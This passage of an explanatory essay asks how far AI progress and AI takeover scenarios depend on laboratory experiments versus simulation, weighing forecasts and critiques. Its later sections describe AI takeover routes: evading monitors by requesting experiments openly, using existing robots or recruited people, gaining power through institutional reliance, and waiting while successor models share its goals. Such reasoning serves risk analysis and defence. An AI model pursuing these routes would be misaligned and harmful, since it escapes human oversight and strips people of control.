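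The truth probably lies between Amdahl's law and the formula. Amdahl's law is too pessimistic because better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. The formula seems too optimistic because nobody could learn how a new drug affects people from a thousandth of the usual trials, even with 19 times as much thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a harsher model, in which research runs out of tasks that can be done in parallel. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times faster, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

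They also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. They expect good simulations to replace many experiments in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences. Simulation already does this fairly well for small molecules and walking robots, but not for the effects of switching off unstudied genes. A century of progress mostly in mathematics and software would also change the world very differently from one that included new medicines and machines.

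Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, even if its methods improve quickly. Like Lee, they point to driverless cars, whose developers had to learn gradually on real roads because mistakes there are dangerous. Organisations also have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to be laid out differently.

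Amodei responds to arguments of this kind in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but says that businesses are adopting it much faster than any earlier technology and that start-ups may replace the slow ones. He thinks delays will "merely buy us time". His company sells AI to businesses, so he sees adoption closely but also benefits if it is fast. He suggests that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, which would double its size every four to seven years. That growth would be extraordinary, but far slower than the overnight change in the mail-order story.

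### Software first, factories last

AI research itself has much less need of laboratories. To test a new way of training a neural network, researchers train a network with it. The test runs on a computer, but it isn't a simulation of anything else, so there is no gap between the model and the real system. (Researchers usually try an idea on a small network first and hope that it works on a large one, much as aircraft designers extrapolate from wind-tunnel models.)

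*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays in different ways of improving AI. Training a leading model takes about three months. Better chips take many months longer, because manufacturers have to bring the new technology into their factories and make enough chips. Chip researchers also have to run physical experiments. Building more chip factories takes years.

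They then estimate whether progress would keep accelerating after AI took over the work, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. They put the chance at about 50 per cent if AI improves only software, 75 per cent if it also improves chip technology, and 90 per cent if robots build the chip factories too. So acceleration is most likely in the case that needs the most physical work. But if software alone is enough, AI could become far more capable before anyone finished a new factory.

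Programming shows how quickly AI can improve at work that computers can check. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A program can run thousands of times in a day, far more often than most laboratory experiments can.

The need for laboratory experiments might therefore delay superintelligence only slightly but greatly delay the new medicines, materials and machines that people expect from it. Forecasts that give one date for both are likely to be wrong about at least one.

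### One technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will improve very fast once it automates AI research, but doubts that anyone has shown that superhuman AIs would develop such technologies that quickly.

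It proposes that researchers pick one technology and define it exactly, state what they assume about the AI (how many copies run, how fast, and what machines they can control), and then estimate how long development would take. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder worked out a minimal solar power system that plentiful robot labour could build and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

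Epoch AI defends the approach with some past successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they worked. Epoch AI admits that it chose the examples to make its point, and they show only that people can use calculation to find out what is possible. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, and he couldn't have used his equation to predict how many engines would explode before then.

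To estimate how long a technology will take to develop, researchers would also need to know how many rounds of testing it requires. Suppose each round of designing, making and testing a new molecular machine takes three weeks. Cotra's year or two then allows about 17 to 35 consecutive rounds. In the mail-order story, the machine works in the first round. Nobody knows how many rounds would be needed, but people could use evidence from similar projects to debate the number, which would be more useful than arguing about how clever a superintelligence is.

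### Which risks depend on simulation?

| Risk | Does it depend on simulation replacing experiments? |
|---|---|
| A secret takeover within days, using a machine nobody has built before | Yes, almost entirely |
| Dangerous new physical technologies within a year or two | Partly, since any experiments would have to be few or fast |
| AI software improving too fast for people to control | No, researchers test software on computers |
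| A takeover using existing technology and institutions | No |
| A government or company using AI to seize power | No, it can run its own experiments |
| Sudden loss of office jobs | No |

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about several of these, including new weapons and people using AI to seize power. A government that wanted new weapons would already have laboratories and test sites, so the need for experiments would slow it down but wouldn't stop it. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Office work rarely involves laboratories, so nothing about simulation makes that more or less likely.

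### Takeover plans that need a laboratory

The physicist who made the band-gap argument used it against Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the mail-order story, in which the AI kills everyone at once. For each step, the physicist asked whether an AI could get it right within the first few tries with almost no experiments. Persuading someone to help seemed easy enough, but the physicist thought the AI probably couldn't design the machine, predict its effects on every human body, or make the attack work everywhere at once under those limits. The physicist gave a chance of over 99 per cent that at least one step would fail this test, but called these judgements guesses, some of them about unfamiliar fields.

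If three steps are in serious doubt and independent of each other, their chances of success must average less than about 22 per cent for the whole plan's chance to fall below 1 per cent. Chances that low are a reasonable guess for an untested machine of a new kind. But the steps aren't independent, because an AI that could design the machine without tests would probably also be unusually good at predicting what the machine would do next. So 99 per cent confidence that the plan would fail seems too high, although success at the first attempt still looks unlikely.

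An AI that needs experiments would have to find a laboratory, get people to work there and wait for results, which might stretch a plan from weeks to years. It would also make more mistakes, because it couldn't test everything. Most importantly, according to the physicist, each experiment would give people a chance to notice what was happening while they could still shut the AI down. The physicist therefore suggested watching for suspicious experiments, perhaps with help from other AIs.

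In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without people. Thirty years is enough time for about 520 three-week rounds of testing. His argument is partly about supply chains. Even a pencil depends on miners, loggers, sailors and power stations, and an AI that killed everyone too early would soon have no electricity or spare parts. Taking over existing factories wouldn't be enough, because people still have to supply them with materials and adjust the machines for each new product.

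The 30-year estimate comes from past inventions. Sokolsky counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft, 36 from the first synthetic mRNA to an mRNA vaccine, and 40 from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb. These figures depend heavily on the dates he chose. Factories built tens of thousands of aircraft during the First World War, within 15 years of the first flight, and the bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. One reader objected that some inventions took so long only because few people were working on them. Thirty years is therefore a fair guess for inventions pursued without much urgency, but it isn't a minimum.

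Sokolsky expected AI to reach human level around 2040 and then spend decades persuading people to let it run factories and experiments. After that, he thinks it would probably destroy humanity, much as Yudkowsky fears.

### Plans that need no new science

The physicist accepted that an AI might have better plans. Critics went further, saying that ruling out one plan proves very little because a more intelligent opponent would look for one that people hadn't considered. Yudkowsky had offered his scenario only as a lower bound on what an AI could do. The physicist replied that some things are impossible for anyone, so people who believe in a workable plan should describe one. That demand is fair if they claim that takeover is certain, but less so if they claim only that it is a serious risk, since people often lose to stronger opponents without being able to predict how.

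An AI could also choose a plan that uses only existing technology. Sokolsky thinks this would add little to the danger, because people can already start wars and cause other disasters without AI. But a skilled organisation working day and night to cause a disaster would surely add more than a little. Amodei considers AI's lack of a body the best argument against an AI takeover, but he doesn't find it convincing. An AI could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or get people to act for it, as many already do for someone they have never met.

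An AI might not have to hide, either. If companies and governments came to rely on AI systems for most of their decisions, those systems could gain a great deal of power without inventing anything, and people might find it hard to take it back. An AI could also ask for experiments openly. Amodei's virtual biologists would run thousands of them with everyone's approval, and monitors would have to work out which, if any, served another purpose. Watching for experiments is a much better defence against an AI that has no legitimate access to a laboratory.

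Finally, an AI could wait while people built the laboratories and robots it needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people would have strong reasons to do so. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock could do the work of five people earning $50,000 each, so it would pay for itself in less than six months. In another example, automated factories that mostly build more factories double in number about every two and a half years. Making more copies of a robot that already works takes few new experiments, so slow research wouldn't limit the growth in robots for long.

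Waiting would be risky for the AI too, because people could use the time to discover its intentions or develop better ways of controlling AI. Companies also replace their models often, so an AI that waited for decades would need many generations of successors to share its goals. A slower takeover therefore gives people an advantage, but only if they keep control of how each new generation is made. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself.
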